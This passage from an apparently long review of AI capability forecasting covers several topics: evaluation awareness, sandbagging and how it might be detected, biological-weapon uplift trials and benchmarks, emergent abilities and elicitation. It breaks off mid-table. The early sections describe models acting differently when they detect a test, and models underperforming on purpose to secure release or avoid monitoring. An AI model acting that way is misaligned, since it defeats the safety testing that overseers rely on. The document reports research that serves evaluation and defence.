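OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tested whether coding agents respect warnings they meet during a long task, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of real use. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test runs and in 5% to 24% of real cases.

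The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain this result. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they treated it as a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for one of those instructions has a reason to ignore it.

Hsu and Arnesen tested this experimentally. Telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference to their success rate. Naming the correct aim raised it substantially, and naming the wrong aim lowered it. This may partly explain the result for Fable 5.2, because the added line announced a test and also strongly hinted that it was about behaviour. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and six models from one company are a small sample.

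OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, which the press covered in early December 2026, states that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to test them. An environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. As a result, OpenAI may overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in real use.

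The error from awareness can go in either direction, so developers can't correct for it simply by lowering the alarm threshold, as they could if awareness always made models look safer. OpenAI found that models with better scores on the test tended to behave better in real use, so the test still helped to compare models. But an alarm depends on the score itself, and a test can rank models correctly while putting all of them on the wrong side of the threshold.

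### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test of a dangerous capability might also do worse on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. This would affect the hacking tests in the previous section as much as tests of scheming, and the tests would miss a capability the model has.

According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report discusses the possibility that a model might underperform, either because people instructed it to or of its own accord. It might do so of its own accord to improve its chances of release, for example, or to reduce monitoring of it. Anthropic also thinks its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers currently believe.

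One proposed check comes from clinical psychology, where examiners sometimes suspect a patient of faking memory loss. On a multiple-choice test, someone who knows nothing should score at chance, so someone who scores far below chance must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. With 100 questions and four options each, a guesser gets about 25 right and would get 12 or fewer only about once in a thousand tests.

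*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models told to underperform. The models favoured certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers, and favouring positions doesn't reliably push a score below chance. The check can therefore expose some underperformance, but a score at chance doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) sets up a contest between two teams. The first team prepares five models, training some to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contains a password, and the others as decoys that keep their full ability. The second team has to say which models are underperforming, on which tests, and how confident it is. Because the first team knows the answers, researchers can count misses and false alarms, which they can't do for commercial models. However, a model trained to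 respond to a password may be easier or harder to catch than one that underperforms without such training.

### Tests that models don't recognise

Developers are trying to make their tests more like real use. Anthropic builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how OpenAI has a new model continue anonymised conversations from a recent model. For tasks that involve tools, a separate language model imitates the tools' responses. Mistakes in the imitation can reveal to the model being tested that the situation is artificial, so OpenAI expects to have to improve the simulation as models improve. OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for ways to provoke misbehaviour. It monitors its models during real work too, which avoids the artificial setting but can detect a problem only after the model is in use.

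This makes situational-awareness scores useful even if they can't forecast scheming. Li and colleagues recommend publishing them alongside safety-test results, so that readers can judge how far to trust a good result. At least one evaluator has already acted on this kind of evidence. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic report in which an outside organisation declined to give an assessment of a new model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the organisation considered its own results unreliable.

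## Does a model's scientific knowledge foresee help with biological weapons?

A model could hack or scheme by itself, but building a biological weapon still takes a person in a laboratory. The target capability is therefore uplift, meaning how much better a person does with a model than without one. The usual proposed precursor is knowledge synthesis, which means recalling expert knowledge, combining pieces scattered across papers and manuals, and using them to work out why an experiment failed. A novice would normally need an experienced colleague for this.

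### From exam questions to troubleshooting

Early tests, such as the 2024 WMDP benchmark (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), measured recall. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It is called a proxy because the questions cover knowledge closely related to weapons rather than the most dangerous information itself. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI in science, reports that several models now match or exceed experts on the biology questions, so the test can do little to show which of them is more dangerous. Picking the right answer from a short list is also easier than solving an unfamiliar problem.

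The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, comes closer to knowledge synthesis. Its 322 questions, some with images, concern problems that arise in virology laboratories. The person or model answering must pick every correct statement from a list, with no credit for a partly correct answer. With four statements, someone guessing would be right about one time in sixteen.

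This strict scoring helps explain the experts' low scores. According to *Reasoning4Sciences*, virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of them. Models also did better than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini scored 45.1% on such a test, and experts scored 38.4%. Models with extended reasoning consistently did better than their standard versions, so these scores may partly reflect general capability.

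Open-weight models can now score highly too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that its open-weight model Beam scored 52% on the text-only questions of the VCT, where experts scored 21.1%. Beam tied for third among 13 models. Its score isn't directly comparable with o3's, which also covers questions that include images.

### A trial in a real laboratory

A developer that used expert-level performance on the VCT as a warning threshold would have been warned in April 2025. It was still unclear then whether a novice could use these models to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do, according to a post for METR (2026) by a co-author of the trial that followed.

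Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that model how a scientist makes a virus from its known genetic sequence. The three core steps were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a type of virus that researchers use in gene therapy. The participants received goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. A random half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

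Four of the 77 participants with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. But participants with models had the higher success rate in four of the five separate tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks. They estimated that models make success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes both no effect and a modest reduction in success. Participants with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 recorded steps. These results suggest some benefit, but the combined analysis deserves less weight than the planned comparison because the team chose it after the fact.

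### Why both results can be right

The trial had little power to detect a moderate effect. Its designers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core sequence. At the completion rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Two more completions in the model group would have put that group ahead of the internet group.

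Even so, the trial is evidence against very large effects. For the core sequence, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62. At least for novices using mid-2025 models under these conditions, this excludes a fivefold improvement, which *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests as an example of the smallest effect a safety trial should be designed to detect.

The VCT and the trial also measured different things. Experts wrote the VCT's questions in technical language and had already picked out the relevant details. A novice whose cell culture is dying has to notice what is wrong, describe it and judge whether the model's answer makes sense. Novices can also learn some things more easily by watching than by reading, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model.

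Hands-on skill explains only part of the gap between test and trial. Another part was a shortage of reliable knowledge, which a knowledge test is supposed to detect. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because it depends on techniques people usually learn from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it, and models seemed to help most on this task. Models helped less with assembling DNA, which depends more on exact information, because they frequently gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as those of the internet group.

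How participants used the models may also have affected the results. Usage ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. But participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so more use alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap. The four hours of training beforehand may not have been enough to teach participants to question a model well.

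### Larger gains on paper

People gain more from models when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours to work on questions and programming tasks related to biosecurity. Many of the models were also used in Hong and colleagues' trial. On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, and experts scored 22.2%.

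Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate across all eight sets of tasks, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times. The VCT result also depends on only ten participants, who each answered many questions.

On one virology design task in the study, both groups received the key published paper at the start, and the models' advantage disappeared. Novices scored 53% with models and 58% without. This would be expected if models mainly help people find and combine scattered knowledge. But the evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to answer. Novices also often did worse than the models they were using. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49%, while novices with models scored 25%. Much of a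 model's knowledge can therefore fail to reach the user even when no laboratory work is involved.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is also more worrying than Hong and colleagues' main result. It reports that non-experts with access to models were almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan for recovering a virus than those with only the internet. A feasible plan is closer to the danger than a test answer, but someone still has to carry it out.

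Developers have run trials of their own. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* collects their results together with those of RAND, an American research organisation, and expresses each as a ratio of performance with a model to performance without one. The table adds the two studies described above:

| Trial | Task | Ratio | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Planning a biological attack | 0.94 | No |
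| OpenAI, 2024 | Research questions on biological threats | 1.15 | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Written plans for acquiring a weapon | 2.1 | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Written plans for acquiring a weapon | 2.5 | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | Reconstructing a virus | 1.97 | Not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | Virology Capabilities Test | 5.4 | Yes |
| Hong and colleagues | Core laboratory sequence | 0.79 | No |

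The ratios appear to rise with newer models and to fall when people have to do physical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, likewise suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. But the trials also differ in participants, scoring and size, and Anthropic's reports often leave out the number of participants. The differences in the ratios therefore can't all be attributed to the models or the type of work.

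Amazon ran a much larger planning trial, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In it, 527 non-experts wrote plans for simulated chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without an unreleased model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one.

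| Type of weapon | Model-assisted plans rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemical and radiological plans received almost the same share of expert-level ratings, but only the radiological ones showed material uplift. The quality of the instructions was therefore a poor guide to how much the model had added, possibly because people could already find much of the chemical information online. Gupta and colleagues conclude that general benchmarks alone can't predict uplift in a particular domain. Their strict criterion could have missed a smaller improvement in the biological plans. Amazon added safeguards against the radiological uplift and found in a later test that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

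### Forecasts that missed in both directions

Specialists did not foresee when models would reach expert level on the VCT. For its 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. It asked them when a model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. Most expected this to happen after 2030. Working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the Institute found that o3 had already done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

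The participants also estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, deliberately or by accident. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the best team on the VCT, so the experts treated the test as a strong warning sign. Their median estimate was slightly lower, at 1.25%, if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, even though that is far closer to the actual danger. These medians come from separate, difficult judgments and needn't be perfectly consistent, but they suggest that the experts did not clearly distinguish a high test score from the ability it was supposed to predict.

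In the next survey, forecasters made the opposite error. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict the outcome of Hong and colleagues' trial. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with models would complete the core sequence, about five times the actual figure. The forecasters also expected 12% of the internet group to finish, but 6.6% did. Virologists were the furthest off, forecasting 40% for the model group and 30% for the internet group.

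Experts underestimated how soon models would pass the test and overestimated how much such models would help a novice. Better forecasts of VCT scores would not have corrected the overestimate, since o3's result was already public when Parry and colleagues ran their survey. The forecasters lacked a good estimate of how test scores translate into laboratory success.

In this second survey, the median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, even though a model had already met the condition under which the earlier experts put the risk at 1.5%. The two surveys had different samples and defined the outbreak slightly differently, so this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

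The expert-level VCT score may have been a false alarm or an early one. OpenAI has applied its High designation in biology to models as a precaution. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of the model group to succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have reported results yet. Reflection AI says its own wet-lab trials are only beginning.

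### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Laboratory trials take so long that new models appear before the results do. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* therefore proposes using trials of older models to predict uplift from newer ones:

*U* ≈ *β*₁*BM*₁ + *β*₂*BM*₂ + … + *β*ₙ*BM*ₙ

Here *U* is uplift, the ratio of people's performance with a model to their performance without one. Each *BM* is the model's score on a benchmark, and each weight *β* is how much uplift changes with a one-point change in that score. A developer could estimate a new model's uplift from cheap benchmark tests, and run human trials only as spot checks or when the estimate exceeds a threshold set in advance. For biology, the paper suggests combining graduate-level biology exams with tests of how reliably a model follows instructions.

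To estimate the weights, researchers would need uplift results for many models, all from the same task and with similar participants. Otherwise, models with the same benchmark scores can have different uplift results, which no set of weights can fit. For example, the studies by Hong and by Zhang used many of the same models, but their ratios were 0.79 and 5.4.

Very few results of that kind exist. The longest series on a single biological task in the paper's review covers three models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (ratio 1.32), Claude Opus 4 (1.82) and Claude Opus 4.5 (1.97). An equation with a constant and two benchmarks has three unknowns, so it would fit three results perfectly even if the benchmarks were unrelated to uplift.

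Correlated benchmarks make the weights harder to estimate. If scores on two benchmarks rise together, the data can't show which benchmark should get the weight. For two benchmarks with correlation *r*, the uncertainty of each weight grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − *r*²). Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, which gives a factor of 1.6. A correlation of 0.95 gives a factor of 3.2.

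An example with real uplift ratios and invented benchmark scores shows the effect. Suppose the three Claude models score 30, 40 and 50 on one biology test and 32, 40 and 50 on another, and a new model scores 55 and 60. The first row below uses the published ratio for Claude Opus 4, and the second assumes that its trial had come out slightly lower:

| Ratio for Claude Opus 4 | Weight of first test | Weight of second test | Predicted ratio for the new model |
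|---|---|---|---|
| 1.82 | +0.190 | −0.175 | 1.2 |
| 1.60 | −0.008 | +0.045 | 2.4 |

Changing the result of one trial by 0.22 reverses the sign of both weights and doubles the forecast. Errors of that size are plausible, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a ratio of 2.1 in one of Anthropic's trials of written weapons plans and 1.5 in another.

Researchers could get more stable weights by using a single predictor, such as a general capability score, but then they couldn't tell whether biological knowledge improves the forecast. When few people succeed unaided, one person's result can also change the ratio a lot. In Hong and colleagues' trial, one fewer success in the internet group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 0.99. More trials of the same design would help with both problems, but they are slow. Hong and colleagues needed 153 people for eight weeks to produce one ratio, and published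 it six months after the trial ended.

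## Why do some abilities appear suddenly?

The proposed uplift equation assumes that every extra point on a benchmark adds the same amount of uplift. Some abilities develop less steadily, with scores that stay near zero through several sizes or generations of models and then climb quickly. The early scores therefore don't help predict the later ones.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of emergent abilities. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers until training used about 2 × 10²² operations, when their scores jumped. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped at about 10²³, so the same ability can appear at different scales in different models.

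A failure at one scale can also mislead people about what larger models will be able to do. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause and suggested trying another. Google later trained PaLM, which had the same general design but used about eight times as much computation. PaLM scored above chance.

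### The dispute over scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that most sudden jumps in ability result from how researchers score answers. As models grow, their chance of getting each token right tends to rise smoothly, but an exact-match score gives credit only when the whole answer is right. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, and the digits are independent, its score on five-digit answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%.

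Multiple-choice grading can produce a jump from an even smaller change. If a model's probability for the correct one of two options rises from 0.48 to 0.52, its grade on that question goes from 0 to 1. The squared error, a continuous score, falls only from 0.27 to 0.23.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden improvement depends on the scoring method, using GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the sudden improvement became gradual. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models did better than chance. A short test can miss such small successes. A model that solves 0.5% of problems will score zero on a 100-question test about six times in ten. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under exact-match or multiple-choice scoring.

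Schaeffer drew a reassuring conclusion. He told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The experiments do show that many published jumps depended on how performance was scored. But Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the probability small models assigned to the right answers rose with scale while their accuracy stayed flat. They noted that this didn't let them predict the scale at which accuracy would rise.

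### When the harm gives no partial credit

A researcher can give partial credit on an arithmetic test, but some harms are all-or-nothing. An attacker who wants to steal a file fails if the model completes every step except the last, although a partial attack can still do damage and a skilled person might finish it. For these harms, exact-match scoring is the right measure, and a sudden jump in the score reflects a real jump in risk.

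Long tasks make such jumps steep. If a task has *n* independent steps and a model succeeds at each with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*ⁿ. For 32 steps, the number in AISI's range "The Last Ones", the formula gives:

| Success rate per step | Average steps completed before a failure | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% |
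| 99% | 27 | 72% |

Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 91% adds about 1.5 percentage points to the chance of completing the task, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 20.

The steps of a real task aren't independent. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that the formula doesn't require them to be, as long as *p* means the chance of succeeding at a step after succeeding at all the earlier ones. But a tester who scores steps separately measures an average, and using that average in the formula can give a poor estimate. For example, a model might understand the network in half its attempts and succeed at 99.9% of steps in those, but at only 80% in the other half. Its average would be 90%, so the formula would predict that it completes the task in 3% of attempts, when it would actually do so in 48%.

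Steps of unequal difficulty can cause the opposite error. If a model has a 99% chance of passing each of 31 steps and a 5% chance of passing one other, the average is 96%, which would suggest a 28% chance of completing all 32. The true chance is under 4%. Something like this may have happened on AISI's range, where Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. If the steps were equally difficult, that average would imply success in about one attempt in five, but the model never finished. There were few attempts, so chance could also explain the result.

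Agents can also recover from mistakes. If a model succeeds at 90% of steps and can retry once whenever it notices a failure, its chance of completing all 32 depends heavily on how often it notices:

| Share of failures the model notices | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Half | 16% |
| All | 72% |

The model is no better at the individual steps in the last row than in the first. Tests of single steps would therefore miss the improvement, so a useful precursor test would have to include mistakes for the model to find and fix. The calculation somewhat overstates the model's ability, since some mistakes, such as alerting a security team, can't be undone.

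### One missing skill

A target ability may also need several skills, in which case it appears only when the last of them develops. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studied this with image generators trained on pictures of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training pictures covered four of the eight combinations of shape, color and size. The hardest test was to draw a small blue triangle, which differed from the nearest training picture in two of these three attributes.

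The model learned rough shapes and sizes by about the fourth pass through the training data. It learned to draw small blue triangles only around the 40th pass, because until then it couldn't reliably make unfamiliar objects blue. The average of its scores for shape, colour and size rose smoothly throughout, while the product of the three jumped. Partial credit was misleading here because a model with perfect scores on two skills and zero on the third would average 67% but be unable to do the task. Testers therefore need to see the three scores separately.

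Okawa and colleagues also give a simple formula for the effect. If a model has probability *p* of learning each skill in any period, and never forgets one, the chance that it has all *n* skills after *t* periods is:

*P* = (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ)ⁿ

With *p* at 5%, a target that needs one skill is more likely than not to have arrived after 14 periods. A target that needs five skills reaches that point after 40 periods, and one that needs 25 reaches it after 71. The wait therefore grows more slowly than the number of required skills.

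The formula assumes that models learn the skills independently and at equal rates, which is unlikely for language models. Okawa and colleagues found a partly similar pattern with photographs of faces, but they caution against applying their results directly to large models. The idea would still fit AISI's Zero Energy range if original research was the skill that older models lacked.

### A new solution inside the network

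Sometimes a network changes how it solves a problem. The best-known example is *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples but remains at chance on new ones. After much more training, it suddenly gets the new ones right. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes work by Agarwal, Morcos and Krishnamurthy in which structures inside the network formed gradually while its accuracy on new examples stayed flat. The error on the training examples couldn't reveal this change because it was already close to zero.

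In a related effect called abrupt learning, the error on the training examples drops suddenly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces such jumps to the moment a model learns which few earlier tokens to attend to. The study measured the probability of the correct token, a continuous score of the kind that removed the jumps in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments. Abilities still rose sharply, both during training and from one model size to the next, so scoring can't explain every jump. These jumps don't show up in the model's overall error.

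### The luck of the training run

Training begins from random numbers, and a different random start, or *seed*, can give a different result. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they can mistake luck for an effect of size.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of random seeds to train small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some models doing well and others failing almost completely. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

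No model succeeded below a certain depth or width, but some runs succeeded just above that minimum. Models had to be much larger before most runs succeeded, so someone who trained one model per size would probably have placed the minimum too high. The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error.

The researchers found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models. Training a large model 80 times would have cost too much, so they randomised the last layers of existing models and trained them further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored near zero. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% all of them scored at about chance or better. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, consistently scored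 at about chance or better at 10%. Much of this jump came from learning to answer in the required format, so it is weaker evidence of a sudden gain in knowledge or reasoning.

If these results carry over to the largest models, a developer can at best know the odds that a planned run will produce an ability. Repeating small runs helps to estimate those odds. If one run in ten produces the ability, a developer who trains a single model probably won't see it, but training 20 models gives an 88% chance of seeing it at least once.

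### Jumps during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the training stage that produced the reasoning models, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. A model that never succeeds gets no reward, so it has little to learn from. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses this mathematically for a mixture of shorter and longer tasks. If the longer tasks are much harder, the reward on them stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly to near-perfect.

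*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports such a jump on tasks that the original model failed in every sampled attempt. The researchers first rewarded the model for each check its answer passed, and then only for passing all of them. For about 450 training steps after the switch, the model passed every check in fewer than 1% of attempts. Then it found the key strategy, and its success rate eventually rose by almost 100 percentage points.

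Averages over many problems are more predictable. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) finds that the average pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems follows a predictable S-shaped curve once the earliest part of training is excluded. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models with lower error after ordinary training did better after reinforcement learning, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.99. Developers may therefore be able to forecast the average benefit of reinforcement learning. Such a forecast is less useful for predicting a particular dangerous ability, because an average can rise smoothly while individual abilities jump at different times.

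Reinforcement learning may also make an existing ability more reliable without adding a new one. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) cites experiments by Yue and colleagues in which the original model, given enough attempts at each problem, overtook the version trained with reinforcement learning. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has about a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300. If training raises that success rate to 90%, a test with one attempt per problem shows a large jump, but a test with 300 attempts would probably have revealed the ability before training. This explanation works less well for the tasks in *RL Grokking Recipe*, unless the original model's successes were too rare to appear in the sample.

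### Jumps without a new model

In the cases so far, training changed the model. Scores can also jump when testers improve the elicitation and leave the model alone. The standard example is GPT-4 Turbo, whose score on buffer-overflow flaws rose from 5% to 71% with better tools. The original test gave the model a program and required an immediate answer, with no room for written reasoning. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, let models reason, run code, use a debugger and check their answers. These were the average scores, where 1 is perfect:

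| Model | No tools, 1 attempt | No tools, 20 attempts | With tools, 1 attempt | With tools, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The scores include partial credit, so GPT-4 Turbo's original 5% doesn't mean it exploited one flaw in twenty. When Glazunov and Brand repeated the test without tools, every success was partial. Allowing more attempts, still without tools, raised the score to only 20%.

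The tools did almost nothing for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they put the newer OpenAI model far ahead of it. The two had looked equally weak without tools, so testing them that way had hidden a real difference. Small changes to the instructions also affected scores. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling the models to find and exploit a flaw, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. They still thought that models would have to improve substantially before they could make much difference to professional security researchers.

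Giving a model more computing power can also make an ability appear suddenly. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that the number of tokens a model needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. An hour of human work takes millions of tokens and a week's work takes billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a model may score zero on a task it could have finished with more tokens. For the most capable models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated length of cyber tasks they could complete with 80% success from about 2 hours of human work to 14.

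The token limit also affects how fast progress appears to be. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. A forecast based on the lower limit may therefore predict that a dangerous capability will arrive later than it actually does.

This kind of jump is easier to anticipate than most. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), each doubling of the token limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Testers can plot the score at several limits and see whether it is still rising at the highest one. About 8% of the tasks needed between 10 million and 50 million tokens. With a limit of 50 million, an attempt cost about $10 on average, which many attackers could afford.

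More computing power helps much more on some tests than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared the token limits that testers typically use with much larger ones. The larger limits added about 12 percentage points on the mathematics test FrontierMath and on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. They added only 0.3 points each on SWE-Bench Pro, a software test, and HealthBench, a medical one.

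Feedback explains some of these differences. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it didn't. The cyber tests also told models when they had succeeded. That is fairly realistic for hacking, where an attacker can usually see whether an exploit worked, but much less so for biology, where an experiment can take weeks. Security teams may benefit less than attackers from larger budgets. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a larger budget gave models more chances to recover on hacking challenges but did not meaningfully improve their performance on a defensive task.

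Testers can check whether a jump came from the model or from elicitation by running the older model under the new conditions. If it improves just as much, the new model wasn't the cause. The distinction matters because better tools can arrive after a model's release. A developer can withdraw a model it hosts, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Which jumps leave a trail

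These causes call for different measurements, and some leave very little to measure:

| Cause of the jump | What may change earlier | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing scoring | Probability of the right answer; success on a larger test | Nobody may know what probability the target needs |
| Many steps in a row | Success at each step; recovery from mistakes | A single hard step can stop every attempt |
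| A missing skill | A separate score for each skill | An average hides the missing skill, and the list may be incomplete |
| A new internal solution | Structures inside the network | Scores may stay flat until the jump |
| Luck of the training run | Share of small runs that succeed | The outcome of one large run remains uncertain |
| Reinforcement learning | Partial credit; rare successes over many attempts | The model may find the key strategy suddenly |
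| Better elicitation | Scores at rising budgets | Future tools may work differently |

The first two causes give the clearest early signs, but forecasting from them requires precise measurements. If testers estimate a model's success rate per step at 96%, give or take two percentage points, its chance of completing a 32-step task could be anywhere from 14% to 52%.

Sudden gains are hardest to predict when a model learns a new internal way to solve a task, because its behaviour may show no sign of the change beforehand, even on larger tests or tests that give partial credit. Researchers have demonstrated these changes mainly in small networks and on narrow tasks. Nobody has shown that one of them produced a dangerous capability in a commercial model, but developers rarely publish the repeated runs and training records needed to tell.

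## Can a sudden ability be detected before it shows in test scores?

A model can make progress on a task while still scoring zero. It may succeed too rarely for an ordinary test to detect, or it may need only a little more training to succeed. Researchers have looked for this hidden progress by measuring failures more finely, training weaker models on the task, and examining the network itself.

### Counting rare successes

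Suppose a model fails a task 100 times in a row. If its true success rate were 3% and the attempts were independent, this would still happen about one time in twenty, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The tester can therefore rule out only rates above about 3%. That is not very reassuring, since an attacker with a 3% chance per attempt would have a 95% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. In general, *n* failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 3/*n*, so ruling out a success rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failures in a row.

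Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, turned this into a forecasting method called PassUntil. A model keeps answering a question until one or two answers pass, or until it reaches a limit such as 100,000 attempts. The number of passes divided by the number of attempts estimates the success rate. For models of different sizes trained in the same way, they expect that rate to follow the curve

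success rate ≈ exp(−*cN*^(−*α*))

where *N* is the number of parameters and *c* and *α* are constants that differ between tasks. Each time the model grows by a given factor, the logarithm of the success rate shrinks by a constant factor. In this invented example, the two smallest models are enough to fix the whole curve:

| Relative model size | Success rate | Expected successes in 100 attempts |
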